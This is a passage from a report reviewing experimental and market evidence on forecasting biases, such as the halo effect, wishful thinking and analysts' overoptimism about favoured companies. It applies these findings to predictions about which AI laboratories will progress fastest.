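Most of these experiments only collected ratings, but McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, also asked people to forecast. He had 164 students work in small groups that made and sold imaginary spacecraft, then told each group at random that it had done well or badly. The groups had produced about the same number of craft and earned similar profits.

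| Quality that members rated | Average after good news | Average after bad news | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of group members | 24.47 | 21.03 | Yes |
| Leader's consideration for others | 30.93 | 27.77 | Yes |
| Cohesiveness | 27.95 | 26.33 | Yes |
| Communication | 16.71 | 16.24 | No |

Staw's effect appeared again for ability and cohesiveness, though not for communication. McElroy then asked members how many craft they expected to make in the next round and by what percentage they expected profits to rise. The news made no significant difference to either forecast. Members were right not to rely on the news, because the groups given good news did no better in the next round.

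This is evidence against the circular error, at least in this setting. If the news had affected forecasts as much as it affected ratings in Moody's average, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected it. But the members had just spent a round making the craft and could base their forecasts on how that had gone. McElroy suggested the novelty of the task might explain the result. Outsiders who forecast AI progress have no such experience of a laboratory's work and may rely more on its reputation.

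Some evidence suggests that observers rely more on news of success than participants do. In McElroy's experiment, some students made the craft while others had less absorbing staff jobs, which should have left them freer to watch. Yet the staff relied more on the news when they rated their colleagues' motivation and how well the leader organised the work. But most of McElroy's other tests for such differences found none, and Moody found no significant difference between participants and observers across the experiments.

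McElroy also varied how the groups worked, which is closer to the argument that a laboratory will advance quickly because of its culture. In some groups the members interacted more, and the leader, secretly working for the experimenter, treated them more considerately. Members of these groups rated their colleagues' ability at 23.97 on average, against 21.55 in the other groups, although the groups performed no better. The way the groups worked also had a significant effect on both forecasts, but the statistic McElroy reports doesn't show whether the forecasts went up or down.

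The evidence is stronger for some steps of the circular error than for others. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people infer good qualities from success, and Kahneman and Tversky's work on student grades showed that people make overconfident predictions from good qualities. But McElroy tested the whole sequence, from news of success to forecasts of more success, and did not find it.

### When a comparison reverses the effect

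Researchers study the compensation effect by having people judge two groups together. In a typical experiment from *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005), participants read about things that members of two unfamiliar groups had done. These actions made one group look very competent and the other very incompetent, but didn't clearly show how warm either group was. Participants rated the competent group as colder. When the researchers varied warmth instead, participants rated the warmer group as less competent.

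In *You want to appear competent?*, Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt found that negative information about a group's warmth or competence could raise its rating on the other quality, an example of the compensation effect. Similarly, in experiments published in 2008, people rated a country higher on warmth or competence when the country they compared it with was high on the other quality.

*Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner, 2010) reports three experiments in which consumers thought non-profits warmer than businesses but less competent, and so were less willing to buy a product from them. The difference in willingness to buy disappeared when the researchers added subtle signs that the non-profit was credible. People admired an organisation and wanted its product more when it seemed both warm and competent.

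This suggests that a developer with a reputation for kindness could escape the penalty by showing that it is competent. High benchmark scores might do that, but they measure only its current level, so forecasters could still assume that it improves slowly.

Comparison helps to explain when people compensate, because it makes them look for ways in which the groups differ. In-Mind's *Social Judgment* makes a slightly different distinction, reporting that people who judge an individual as warm tend to think that person competent too, but make trade-offs when they judge social groups. A forecaster who thinks mainly of a laboratory's chief executive may therefore show the halo effect, while one who compares its staff with a rival's may compensate.

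The other condition is that the two qualities are warmth and competence. *Direct and Indirect Dimensional Compensation* reports that the halo effect returns when people compare two groups on competence and a quality other than warmth, such as healthiness. Compensation is therefore more than a general habit of giving each group something good. *The dynamics of compensation* notes that many studies have documented the effect but only a few have examined the conditions that produce it.

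For a developer with a reputation for being careful, the prediction depends on whether forecasters see that care as concern for the public, which is a form of warmth, or as thorough work, which is a form of competence. The table assumes that they also expect a more competent developer to progress faster.

| How forecasters interpret care | Developer judged alone | Developer compared with a careless rival |
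|---|---|---|
| Concern for the public | Forecast too fast (halo effect) | Forecast too slow (compensation effect) |
| Thorough work | Forecast too fast (halo effect) | Forecast too fast (halo effect) |

The entries describe errors relative to the best forecast, which may differ between careful and careless developers. Safety testing can delay a release, so a somewhat lower forecast for a careful developer could be correct. It would show a compensation effect only if forecasters lowered it by more than the delay justified.

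Questions about who will lead in AI always involve a comparison, but people may not make it the way these participants did. Someone who has followed one laboratory for years may form an opinion of it alone and add the rivals afterwards. The wording of the question could then matter, because people asked "How much will this laboratory improve next year?" are more likely to judge it separately, and to make a trade-off when asked "Which of these two will improve faster?"

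### What a direct test would require

These experiments concerned lecturers, student groups, invented communities and consumer products. To find out whether the same biases affect forecasts about AI, a researcher could randomly assign participants descriptions of imaginary developers, as in the earlier example of the laboratory that gave to charity, and vary only how careful the developer was.

Some participants would read about one developer, either careful or careless, and others would read about one of each. If the halo effect dominates, people who read about a single developer should forecast more progress when it is careful than when it is careless. If compensation dominates in comparisons, people who read about both should forecast less progress for the careful one. Comparing these forecasts with forecasts based on a description that doesn't mention care would show whether participants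 were raising one forecast or lowering the other.

The wording about care would also matter, because "delays releases to protect the public" and "checks every result twice" might produce opposite errors, for the reasons in the table. The researcher could keep release dates the same in every version, so that participants had no reason to expect a careful developer to lose time.

Participants should forecast a number, such as the points each developer will gain on a named index in the next year. If they only had to pick a winner, a higher forecast for one developer would look the same as a lower forecast for the other. Asking separately for each developer's current score would show whether participants had confused its current score with its rate of progress.

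Such an experiment would need about 38 people for each of the two descriptions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as Moody's average of 0.65 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.2, which may be more realistic when participants also have figures for chips and past scores, it would need about 390 people per description.

A version of Staw's experiment could also test the circular error. The researcher would give everyone the same benchmark scores, then tell a random half that the press had called the developer's last model a triumph and the other half that the press had called it a disappointment. Everyone would then rate the developer's culture and forecast its progress. The experiment would need both answers because McElroy's participants changed their ratings without changing their forecasts.

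## Experiments on predicting that the preferred side will win

Researchers can test for desirability bias, or wishful thinking, by changing what people stand to gain from a result while keeping the evidence about it the same. Surveys can't establish that this bias exists, even when most people expect their preferred side to win. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. In another study, 93% of more than 1,000 soccer fans predicted a win for their own team.

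Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite both figures but found "surprisingly thin" evidence that wanting a result makes people expect it. Voters may instead come to support a candidate because they expect that candidate to win. Knowing one thing about a candidate, such as that they are thoughtful, can also make people both like the candidate and expect them to succeed. The same explanations could apply to a poll in which Americans expect American AI companies to win.

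Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments that varied what participants wanted and gave them no control over the result. They found 30, most of them about games of chance.

### Card draws

In the earliest of these experiments, published in 1951, R. W. Marks told children how many of the cards in a pack were picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost a point in others. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a much smaller bias. In a 1953 version, students expected to draw the marked card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

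The review's averages differ greatly depending on how the researchers asked the question.

| Event | Form of answer | Average effect of wanting the outcome | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance | Outright prediction | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high | 841 |
| Game of chance | Likelihood or confidence | 0.01 standard deviations | 286 |
| Contest or other real event | Likelihood | 0.20 standard deviations | 409 |
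| Contest or other real event | Outright prediction | No experiments found | – |

Wanting a card multiplied the odds that people would predict it by 2.26, which is a large effect. If 40% of people would predict a card they didn't want, about 60% would predict it if they did. Rewarding people for accuracy made little difference. Wanting an outcome has a small effect on the probability people give it in real events. Someone who wanted the outcome would give it a higher probability than someone who didn't about 56% of the time.

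One likely reason for the difference is that people who know that half of the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability. When asked which card will come up, they have to choose, and the prize gives them a reason to favour one answer. Forecasters of AI progress have no known proportion to report, so the contest experiments are a better guide to what they might do.

### Contests between two sides

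Paul Price (2000) arbitrarily divided participants into two teams for a dart-throwing contest. Everyone threw one dart while the others watched. Price then repeatedly picked one contestant from each team and asked the rest how likely each was to land closer to the bull's-eye. Participants rated their teammate's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. A 10-point gap could mean that one team said 55% and the other 45%, so neither had to be far wrong. But the participants had only just joined their teams, whereas someone forecasting AI progress may have worked for a company or lived in a country for decades.

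In a 1999 experiment, Klein offered participants $15 if a particular person won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize did not affect the probabilities participants gave before the contest, but it did affect those given by participants who had first learned who won the opening round. These participants seem to have used the result of one round to justify the optimism they already wanted to feel. Forecasters could use a favourite laboratory's high score on a single new benchmark in the same way.

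The evidence that financial interests bias forecasts is weaker. In 1995 Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked people to imagine owning shares in one of two firms competing for a contract, and this didn't change the probabilities they gave. In a second study, participants who could win a real lottery ticket rated the outcome they wanted slightly more likely, by 0.15 standard deviations. The prize had no effect in a third study, about stock market movements, although there the researchers also paid for accuracy.

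Even when a prize raises a forecast, desire may not be the cause. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised participants money if a randomly chosen soccer team won its next match. These participants gave the team a better chance than did participants who would be paid if its opponent won. In a follow-up, the researchers offered no money and only drew attention to one of the teams. Participants again thought that team more likely to win, and the two effects were very similar in size, according to the 2007 working-paper version. The researchers concluded that the apparent wishful thinking might just be an effect of salience, or how much a team stood out.

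Salience could affect forecasts about AI in the same way. A question such as "Will Google have the best model next year?" draws attention to one company, and so does a week of news about it. This could lead forecasters to overrate Google even if they don't admire it or own its shares. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) suggests separating the effects of salience and desire by varying how much people want a result. For example, a researcher could offer some participants $10 and others $100 if the same team wins. The team would stand out in both groups, so a higher forecast in the $100 group would suggest that desire had an effect.

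Salience doesn't easily explain the card results, however. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, repeated the card experiment with a computer announcing the prizes, so that the experimenter couldn't hint at an answer. Each pack contained two kinds of card, and the researchers varied the value of one kind. Participants predicted that kind 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. A card that would lose them money also stands out, so if salience alone explained the results, participants should have predicted the losing card more often than the worthless one.

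Strong feelings may also make people assign higher odds to outcomes they fear. Vosgerau found that people rated outcomes that were good or bad for them as more likely than neutral ones, and proposed that people mistake their own excitement for a sign that something will happen. If this is right, someone who dreads a Chinese lead in AI might overrate its chances, just as someone who hopes for one might. Desirability bias would instead lead the person who dreads it to underrate its chances.

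Experience doesn't necessarily reduce over-optimism about a favourite. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from fans of American professional football in every week of the 2008 season. The fans could earn rewards for accuracy and saw the results each week, yet they were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. After comparing fans with different favourites and different match-ups, the researchers argued that desire caused the over-optimism. But the fans had chosen their own teams, so the study is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment in which researchers assign the teams. Forecasters of AI progress have fewer chances to learn, because they see fewer results and often disagree about what those results show.

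Krizan and Windschitl's 2009 article describes a study of the 2008 US presidential election that also followed people over time. Voters' preferences shaped their later expectations more than their expectations shaped their later preferences, especially among people who identified strongly with a party.

### When a prediction feels like a guess

To explain the gap between predictions and likelihood judgements, Windschitl and colleagues (2010) argue that people often weigh the evidence fairly but, when they have to guess, lean towards the outcome they want. In one experiment, 44 students gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" about each card draw. The prize affected the hunches but not the assessments.

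The researchers also asked questions that did not involve chance, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and paid participants if a particular answer was true. Participants chose that answer 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52% when it would cost them one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then added questions that almost nobody could answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. On these, the figures were 48% and 31%. Participants therefore showed wishful thinking only when they knew almost nothing that could help them answer.

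Forecasts about AI involve both chance and lack of knowledge. Nobody can know when a laboratory will make a discovery, and outsiders don't know what it has already discovered. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied contests that combined the two. In their first experiment, 53 students predicted the winners of races between toy cars from a blue team and a yellow team. They could hold the cars and look for signs of speed, such as weight and wear, and they earned points towards a snack whenever their own team won.

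When the two cars looked evenly matched, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and students on the blue team 43% of the time. When the yellow car looked faster, the figures were 85% and 83%. Here and across the series of experiments as a whole, preferences mattered most when the evidence was balanced. The researchers had expected more bias on a track with bumps and posts, where luck played a larger part, but they didn't find it.

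In another contest, 256 people recruited online were each assigned one of two robots and had to do a spelling task if their robot lost. They saw two coloured grids for four seconds and predicted which robot had found more squares of a given colour. Being assigned to a robot raised predictions of its victory by about 13 percentage points even when a simple count decided the winner and participants were uncertain only because they hadn't had time to count. The effect was about 20 points when chance also played a part.

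These results suggest that desirability bias affects forecasts more when rivals are close than when they are far apart. In November 2026, different tests put different American companies first, so a forecaster's preferences could easily influence a prediction about which would lead. Preferences were less likely to affect a comparison between the leader and a developer 12 points behind, at least in a forecast about the next few months. The rewards in these experiments were small, though. An investor or government official has much stronger reasons to want a particular result, but may also lose more by being wrong.

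### "Who will win?" and "How likely is it?"

Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, compared questions asking for a prediction with questions asking for a likelihood judgment in real contests. They showed 269 students a recording of a college basketball game between a red and a white team, and promised each student a chocolate bar if the team assigned to them won. They stopped the recording with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was losing by a point. Half of the students said which team they thought would win, and the others said which was more likely to win.

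When asked who would win, 75% of the students chose their own team, compared with 49% when asked who was more likely to win. The two questions should produce the same answers, because the sensible prediction in a two-sided contest is the side more likely to win. The researchers repeated the comparison with 314 students, using an obstacle race between two athletes, one of whom led throughout.

| Contest and participants | Chose own side when asked who will win | Chose own side when asked who is more likely to win |
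|---|---|---|
| Basketball, all students | 75% | 49% |
| Basketball, students assigned to the losing team | 74% | 31% |
| Obstacle race, all students | 82% | 68% |
| Obstacle race, students assigned to the athlete behind | 82% | 44% |

The difference came from supporters of the side that was behind. Most of them predicted that it would win, but when asked about likelihood, most said the other side had the better chance. Supporters of the side that was ahead gave much the same answer to both questions, because the evidence favoured the side they preferred. In a separate study, people thought that a colleague who asked "Which team will win?" was asking more for a hunch than one who asked which team was more likely to win. That may be why predictions of the winner were more biased than judgements of likelihood.

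Experts can be inconsistent in the same way. Park and colleagues cite research in which many petroleum specialists predicted that an exploratory well would succeed even though they put its chance of success below 30%.

Anyone who wants an unbiased forecast of AI progress should therefore ask how likely each actor is to win, and specify the measure and the date. "How likely is it that OpenAI will have the highest score on this index at the end of 2027?" is a better question than "Will OpenAI win?" The wording probably matters most for supporters of an actor that is behind, such as people who hope that open-weight models will overtake closed ones. They may say "open models will win" while privately thinking it less likely than not.

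Asking about likelihood reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. In the obstacle race, 68% of students still thought their own athlete was more likely to win. These experiments also don't show that this wording helps against the halo effect. Park and colleagues' participants had watched the contest before they saw the question, so the difference probably arose when they chose an answer. Admiration for a laboratory may act earlier, by making the evidence look stronger, in which case answers to either wording would be too favourable.

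Forecasters can also pick up bias from other people. Seybert and Bloomfield found that traders in experimental markets bid too much for assets they wanted to do well, even though their first estimates of value were unbiased. Over several rounds, the estimates became too high as well. A careful forecaster who treats other people's bets on AI companies as evidence could become too optimistic in the same way.

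### Probabilities that add to more than 100%

Asking for likelihoods can introduce a different error when there are more than two competitors. Barring ties, only one company can have the highest score on an index, so the companies' probabilities should add up to 100%. People who judge each company separately often give probabilities that add up to much more than 100%.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why. It treats a judged probability as a comparison between the support, or strength of evidence, that a person sees for one possibility and for its alternative:

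judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

People usually see less support for a general description, such as "some other company", than for the same companies named one by one. Suppose five laboratories are equally strong, each with a support of 1. A forecaster who considers all five by name gives each a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the forecaster lumps four of them together and sees a combined support of only 2, the probability for the fifth rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If the forecaster does this for each laboratory in turn, the five probabilities add up to 167%.

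Craig Fox found an even larger excess among fans of professional basketball. He asked them how likely each of the eight teams left in the 1995 playoffs was to win the championship, and their answers added up to about 240%. When he asked how likely each of the two conferences was to produce the winner, the total was about 100%. Fox also asked how much a bet on each team was worth if it paid $160 for a win. The fans valued the eight bets at $287 in total, although all eight together would have paid exactly $160.

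Forecasters can make their probabilities add up to 100% by listing every possible winner, including "anyone else", and dividing each probability by the sum. For example, someone might give Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 40%, Google 35%, all Chinese developers together 15% and anyone else 10%. These add up to 150%, so the corrected figure for Anthropic is 50%/1.5, or about 33%.

This correction keeps the forecaster's favourite in first place and leaves the ratios between companies unchanged, so it doesn't remove a halo effect or desirability bias. A reader who sees only the claim that Anthropic has a 50% chance also can't make the correction. That forecast could be sound, or the forecaster might have given two of Anthropic's rivals almost the same chance.

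### Neglect of competitors

People can also overrate a competitor by focusing on its strengths and forgetting that its rivals may share them. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied this with a game in which players decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and each of the others lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on players' quiz scores in others.

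More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. Excess entry was greatest among people who had volunteered after learning that skill at the quiz would help them win money. They apparently didn't account for their opponents having volunteered for the same reason. The founders of an AI company could make this mistake about their own prospects. The experiment is less direct evidence about outside forecasters, because the players were betting on themselves.

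An experiment that Krizan and Windschitl describe in their 2007 review is closer to an outsider's forecast. Participants judged how likely a teammate was to beat an opponent in each of 20 trivia categories, and earned more if the teammate won. They were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have considered whether their teammate would know the answers but overlooked that the opponent would find the same questions easy or hard. The two errors cancelled out, so participants showed no overall bias towards their own side.

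People don't always neglect competitors in this way. In the toy-car experiments, Windschitl and colleagues thought participants might worry about how the obstacles would affect their own car and forget that the other car faced them too. But adding obstacles didn't make participants more pessimistic, and it made no difference whether a sign above the track read "Opportunity Parkway" or "Hazard Parkway".

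In AI, the risk is greatest when a development affects every actor but the forecaster has read about its effect on only one. If AI tools raise a favourite laboratory's rate of progress from 14 to 24 points a year, and similar tools raise its closest rival's from 14 to 22, the gap between them changes by only 2 points a year. A forecaster who has read only about the favourite may think it is certain to pull away. Forecasters could make the opposite mistake during a shortage of electricity for data centres, if they lower their forecast for one company but not for rivals with the same problem.

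## Evidence from forecasts about companies and inventions

Company growth is the closest well-measured parallel to AI progress. Stock market analysts study a company, form an impression of it and predict how fast its earnings will grow over several years. These predictions can later be checked against the accounts of thousands of companies, whereas AI has only a handful of leading laboratories. Analysts also forecast for a living, unlike the students in most of the experiments.

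### How fast the favourites grew

Most of this research uses long-term growth forecasts from the IBES database. Each forecast is the yearly increase in operating earnings that an analyst expects over a company's next full business cycle, usually three to five years. La Porta (1996), in *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, found that expectations about growth were too extreme, so investors could earn superior returns by betting against them. Shares can do badly for reasons other than slow growth, so comparing the forecasts with later earnings is a more direct test.

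In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) compared forecasts with results for American companies between 1982 and 1998. At the end of each year, they sorted the companies into five groups by forecast, then followed their earnings.

| Group, by analysts' forecast | Median forecast (% a year) | Median growth over the next five years (% a year) | Excess (points) |
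|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 10.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Middle | 12.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Fourth | 15.1 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Highest | 22.4 | 9.5 | 12.9 |

The analysts put the groups in roughly the right order but exaggerated the differences. They expected the top group to outgrow the bottom one by 16.4 points a year, but the real gap was 7.5. Even the least favoured companies fell short of their forecasts by 4 points, so some of the error was optimism about all the companies, which would not have changed the gaps between them. Forecasts for the favourites were too high by a further 9 points, which exaggerated their lead. If AI forecasters err to the same degree, when they expect an admired laboratory to gain 8 points a year more than its rival, the likely difference is less than 4.

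The favourites' real growth was probably lower than the table shows, because the table covers only companies that survived for five years. About 38% of the top group disappeared from the data between the first year and the fifth, compared with 23% of the middle group. The table also leaves out companies that were making a loss at the start, since a growth rate from a negative number is meaningless. To include the companies left out, Chan and colleagues treated each group as a single portfolio, weighted towards large companies. This reduced the gap between the top and bottom groups to 3.3 percentage points a year.

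The forecasts were much more accurate over short periods. In the first year, median earnings grew 18.3% in the top group and 5.1% in the bottom group, both close to analysts' predictions. An impression of an AI laboratory might likewise be a fair guide to its next few months but a poor guide to its position in five years.

One reason for the later disappointment is that fast earnings growth rarely lasts. Among companies that survived for ten years, 3.4% beat the median for earnings growth five years in a row, close to the 3.1% expected if each year were a coin toss. Sales growth was more persistent, with 6.6% of the same companies beating the median five years in a row. AI progress may persist more like sales than earnings, because competitors can wipe out a company's profits by cutting prices but can't lower its models' test scores.

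High share prices can also depend on growth that very few companies achieve. Chan and colleagues considered a company whose shares cost 100 times its expected earnings. Such companies made up about 12% of the American market's value at the end of 1999. For shareholders to earn 10% a year while that ratio falls to a more normal 20 over ten years, the company's earnings have to grow by 29.2% a year, which only about one company in twenty had managed.

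Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, repeated La Porta's analysis with 20 more years of data and found an even larger error for the companies analysts favoured most. Analysts expected earnings at their most favoured tenth of companies to grow by an average of 39% a year. Among companies that made a profit at both the start and the end of the next five years, earnings grew by 11% a year at the favourites and 8% at all the others.

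Investors seem to have shared the analysts' optimism. In the year after the forecasts, shares in the most favoured tenth of companies returned 3%, while shares in the least favoured tenth returned 15%. The favourites' share prices also tended to do badly around earnings announcements, which suggests that the results disappointed investors.

### Extrapolation, overreaction and incentives

The simplest explanation is that analysts extrapolate, assuming that a company that has grown quickly will continue to do so. Average earnings per share in the favoured tenth had risen by 56% in the three years before the forecasts, while those in the least favoured tenth had fallen by 8%.

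Barmpoutis (2014), in *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts*, tested this explanation by grouping companies by share price relative to net assets, a common sign of how highly investors rate a company's prospects. For the most highly priced fifth, analysts' growth forecasts implied operating income four years later that was 21% too high, compared with an error of about 1% for the lowest-priced fifth. Analysts also overestimated the largest companies by 13% and the smallest by less than 1%, so the bias isn't confined to exciting young firms. This matters for AI because several leading developers are very large.

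The result depends on how far ahead analysts look. Their forecasts of the current year's earnings show the opposite pattern, with more optimism about low-priced and small companies, and Barmpoutis reproduced this finding. His explanation is that analysts set these forecasts partly to suit managers, who want to report a profit and beat the previous year's figure. If so, these forecasts reflect what analysts believe less accurately than longer-range forecasts do.

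Bordalo and colleagues argue that analysts overreact to news rather than just extending a trend. They compare an analyst to a doctor whose patient tests positive for a rare disease. The positive result does make the disease more likely, but the doctor immediately thinks of a sick patient and forgets how rare the disease is. Similarly, fast growth makes it more likely that a company is the next Google. Companies that go on to grow by more than 40% a year are more common among analysts' favourites, but analysts greatly overestimate how many there are.

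The theory can be written as a rule for revising an estimate of a company's lasting earning power after a surprise in its earnings:

correct revision = K × surprise

analysts' revision = K × (1 + θ) × surprise

K measures how much the earnings reveal about the company's lasting strength, and θ measures the overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues estimated K at about 0.76 and θ at 0.9. If earnings are 10% higher than expected, analysts should raise their estimate of that strength by 7.6%, but they raise it by about 14.4%.

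Two results support this theory. When analysts had raised a company's growth forecast by 10 points over three years, its growth over the next five years fell short of the new forecast by an extra 3 points a year. Analysts also lowered their forecasts for favoured companies by an average of 2.6 points after earnings announcements, and lowered them even when earnings were better than expected. Someone who mechanically extended past growth would have lowered a forecast only after bad news. Analysts seem to know that fast growth tends to slow down, but they don't allow for it enough at first.

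For AI, this suggests that forecasters should raise their forecast of a developer's progress after it releases a surprisingly good model, but by less than they are inclined to. The right amount depends on K, which nobody has estimated for AI. A model release may reveal either more or less about a laboratory's lasting strength than a year's earnings reveal about a company's.

Incentives are another possible explanation for optimistic forecasts. Most analysts work for brokerage firms, which earn commission when investors trade and fees when companies hire them as investment bankers. Optimistic forecasts help them earn both. In mid-2001, analysts predicted average long-term growth of about 18% for American companies and 11% for foreign companies of roughly the same size. Chan and colleagues suggest that closer ties between analysts and investment banking in the United States could be one reason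 for the difference.

Incentives could explain why analysts were too optimistic even about the companies they ranked last. Incentives are a weaker explanation for why the favourites also disappointed investors, who had no fees to earn and lost money when they were wrong. But investors may have believed forecasts that the analysts did not, so the data don't fully separate honest error from salesmanship.

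Analysts in these studies mostly judged future growth from past growth, and their main error was to allow too little for regression to the mean, so the studies are also not a pure test of the halo effect. The evidence therefore applies more directly to forecasters who expect a laboratory to keep its pace because its recent progress has been impressive than to those who expect fast progress because the laboratory is open or careful about safety.

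Some more specific qualities did help to predict growth. Chan and colleagues tested nine predictors together and found that, over three years or more, spending on research and development had the strongest link with later growth. A company that spent 10% of its sales on research tended to grow about 2.5 percentage points a year faster over five years than one that spent nothing. Once they had accounted for the other predictors, technology and pharmaceutical companies grew no faster than others, and if anything more slowly. Analysts' forecasts added no statistically significant information about earnings growth. All nine predictors together explained only about 3% of the differences in growth between companies.

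### University prestige and the sale of inventions

*The Halo Effect and Technology Licensing* (Sine, Shane and Di Gregorio, 2003) comes closer to testing the halo effect, because it measured a university's general prestige separately from its record. It covered 102 American universities between 1991 and 1998. Universities usually sell companies licences to turn inventions into products, rather than doing so themselves, and the companies have to judge an invention's prospects before anyone knows whether it will work commercially.

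The detailed figures come from an earlier conference version with 108 universities. Sine and colleagues measured prestige with the Gourman Report, which scored each university's graduate programmes from 1 to 5. They chose it because it covered subjects such as literature and law, which have little to do with invention. They counted each university's new licences and options each year.

A prestigious university might sell more licences simply because its past inventions were good. To allow for this, the researchers ran the analysis four times, each time with a different measure of the university's licensing record in the previous year:

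- its total income from licences
- the number of licences it sold per invention
- the number of its licences that earned any income
- its average income per licence

They also allowed for how many inventions the university's staff had reported, how many inventions each licensing officer handled, how much of the research money came from industry, and whether the university had a medical school. One extra point of prestige was associated with 26% to 73% more licences a year, depending on the measure of past success. The result held when they measured prestige with U.S. News and World Report rankings instead.

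Sine and colleagues describe four ways in which prestige could have this effect. Buyers may think better of an invention because they think well of the university, a halo effect. They may also be more likely to hear about the invention, more willing to believe the university's claims about it, or keen to be associated with a famous name. Only the first is necessarily a mistake about the invention's quality. One buyer gave a further reason: "no one ever gets in trouble for licensing from MIT". A buyer who thinks this way may know that a less famous university's invention is just as good.

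The study also couldn't rule out that prestigious universities had better inventions. Last year's licensing income is a rough guide to the quality of this year's inventions, and the prestige score covered science, engineering and medicine as well as the humanities. The researchers could have removed lasting differences between universities by following each one over time to see whether its licensing changed when its prestige did. They decided against this method because it would have excluded universities that sold no licences at all. Prestige scores also hardly changed during those years, so there would have been little change to study.

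Most importantly, the study recorded what buyers chose but not whether they chose well. If prestige had misled them, licences from famous universities should have earned less than buyers expected, just as favoured companies' earnings fell short of expectations. Prices alone wouldn't show whether buyers were misled, because a famous university could get a higher price by bargaining harder, even if the buyer had judged the patent correctly. Shen, Coreynen and Huang (2023), in *Prestige and technology-transaction prices*, studied patents sold by Chinese universities and argue that prestige affects both negotiations and how buyers value a technology.

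Similarly, if businesses buy more from a well-regarded AI developer, sales figures alone don't show whether they overrate its models or whether they expect good support and want a choice they can defend to their managers.

### Praise that follows results

A forecaster who reasons from a company's culture or leadership often learns about them from journalists and business books. Phil Rosenzweig argues that these descriptions largely reflect the company's financial results. When sales and profits rise, people conclude that the company must have a good strategy, a visionary leader and motivated staff. When profits fall, they decide that the strategy was wrong and the staff complacent, even if little inside the company has changed. Groups in Staw's controlled experiment made the same error, remembering themselves as more cohesive after hearing that they had done well.

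Rosenzweig's best-known example, from McKinsey Quarterly's *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions*, is Cisco Systems, a maker of networking equipment. In the late 1990s, when Cisco was growing rapidly, journalists and researchers praised its brilliant strategy, skill in buying other companies and attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, many of the same people called its strategy flawed, its acquisitions haphazard and its customer relations poor. Rosenzweig says that Cisco had not changed much, and it later recovered.

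Commentators changed their minds about the engineering company ABB in the same way. In the 1990s they admired its elegant organisation, its risk-taking culture and its charismatic chief executive, Percy Barnevik. When its results got worse, they called the organisation dysfunctional, the culture chaotic and the chief executive arrogant. Words such as "culture" and "leadership" are vague enough to allow this, because the same behaviour can look bold or reckless depending on the results. Profits are concrete, so people use them to judge qualities they can't observe.

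Both cases depend on Rosenzweig's judgement that the companies stayed much the same. A strategy can also be good in one period and bad in the next. For example, a company that buys others with its own shares will find this harder once its share price has collapsed. Some of the critics may have noticed a real problem that the boom had hidden.

In Fortune magazine's annual survey of admired companies, executives, directors and analysts rate large companies on qualities such as management, innovation and responsibility to the community. In 1994, Brown and Perry showed that companies' earlier financial results strongly influenced these ratings, and they proposed a statistical method for removing the influence. Fryxell and Wang concluded in the same year that nearly all of the ratings reflected opinions of a company's financial potential. A high innovation score is therefore weak evidence that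 a company is innovative, unless researchers first remove the effect of past financial results.

Investors also failed to foresee companies' runs of success, then paid as if the success would continue. Chan and colleagues looked at companies whose earnings growth beat the median for five years in a row. At the start of the five years, investors paid about $1.44 for each dollar of these companies' net assets, which was close to the usual price. By the end they were paying about $2.71, more than for any other group in the comparison.

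Rosenzweig recommends asking what one would think of a company's culture if one didn't know how well the company was performing. A forecaster assessing an AI laboratory could look for facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how many researchers leave each year. Even staff turnover partly depends on results, though, because people are more likely to stay at a company that is doing well.

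Rosenzweig also points out that success in business is relative. General Motors made higher-quality cars with more safety features in 2005 than in the 1980s, yet its share of the American market fell from 35% in 1990 to 25% in 2005 because its competitors had improved faster. Similarly, a forecaster could be right that a good culture will help a laboratory improve but wrong that the laboratory will pull ahead. He adds that leaders find it hard to stay in front because rivals copy their methods and employees move between companies, and both of these happen in AI.

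### When a good reputation causes growth

A good reputation that began as a halo effect may still make it easier for a company to hire good staff, raise money and win customers, which can make it grow. If so, a forecaster who expects more from an admired company is partly right, even if the admiration was undeserved at first.

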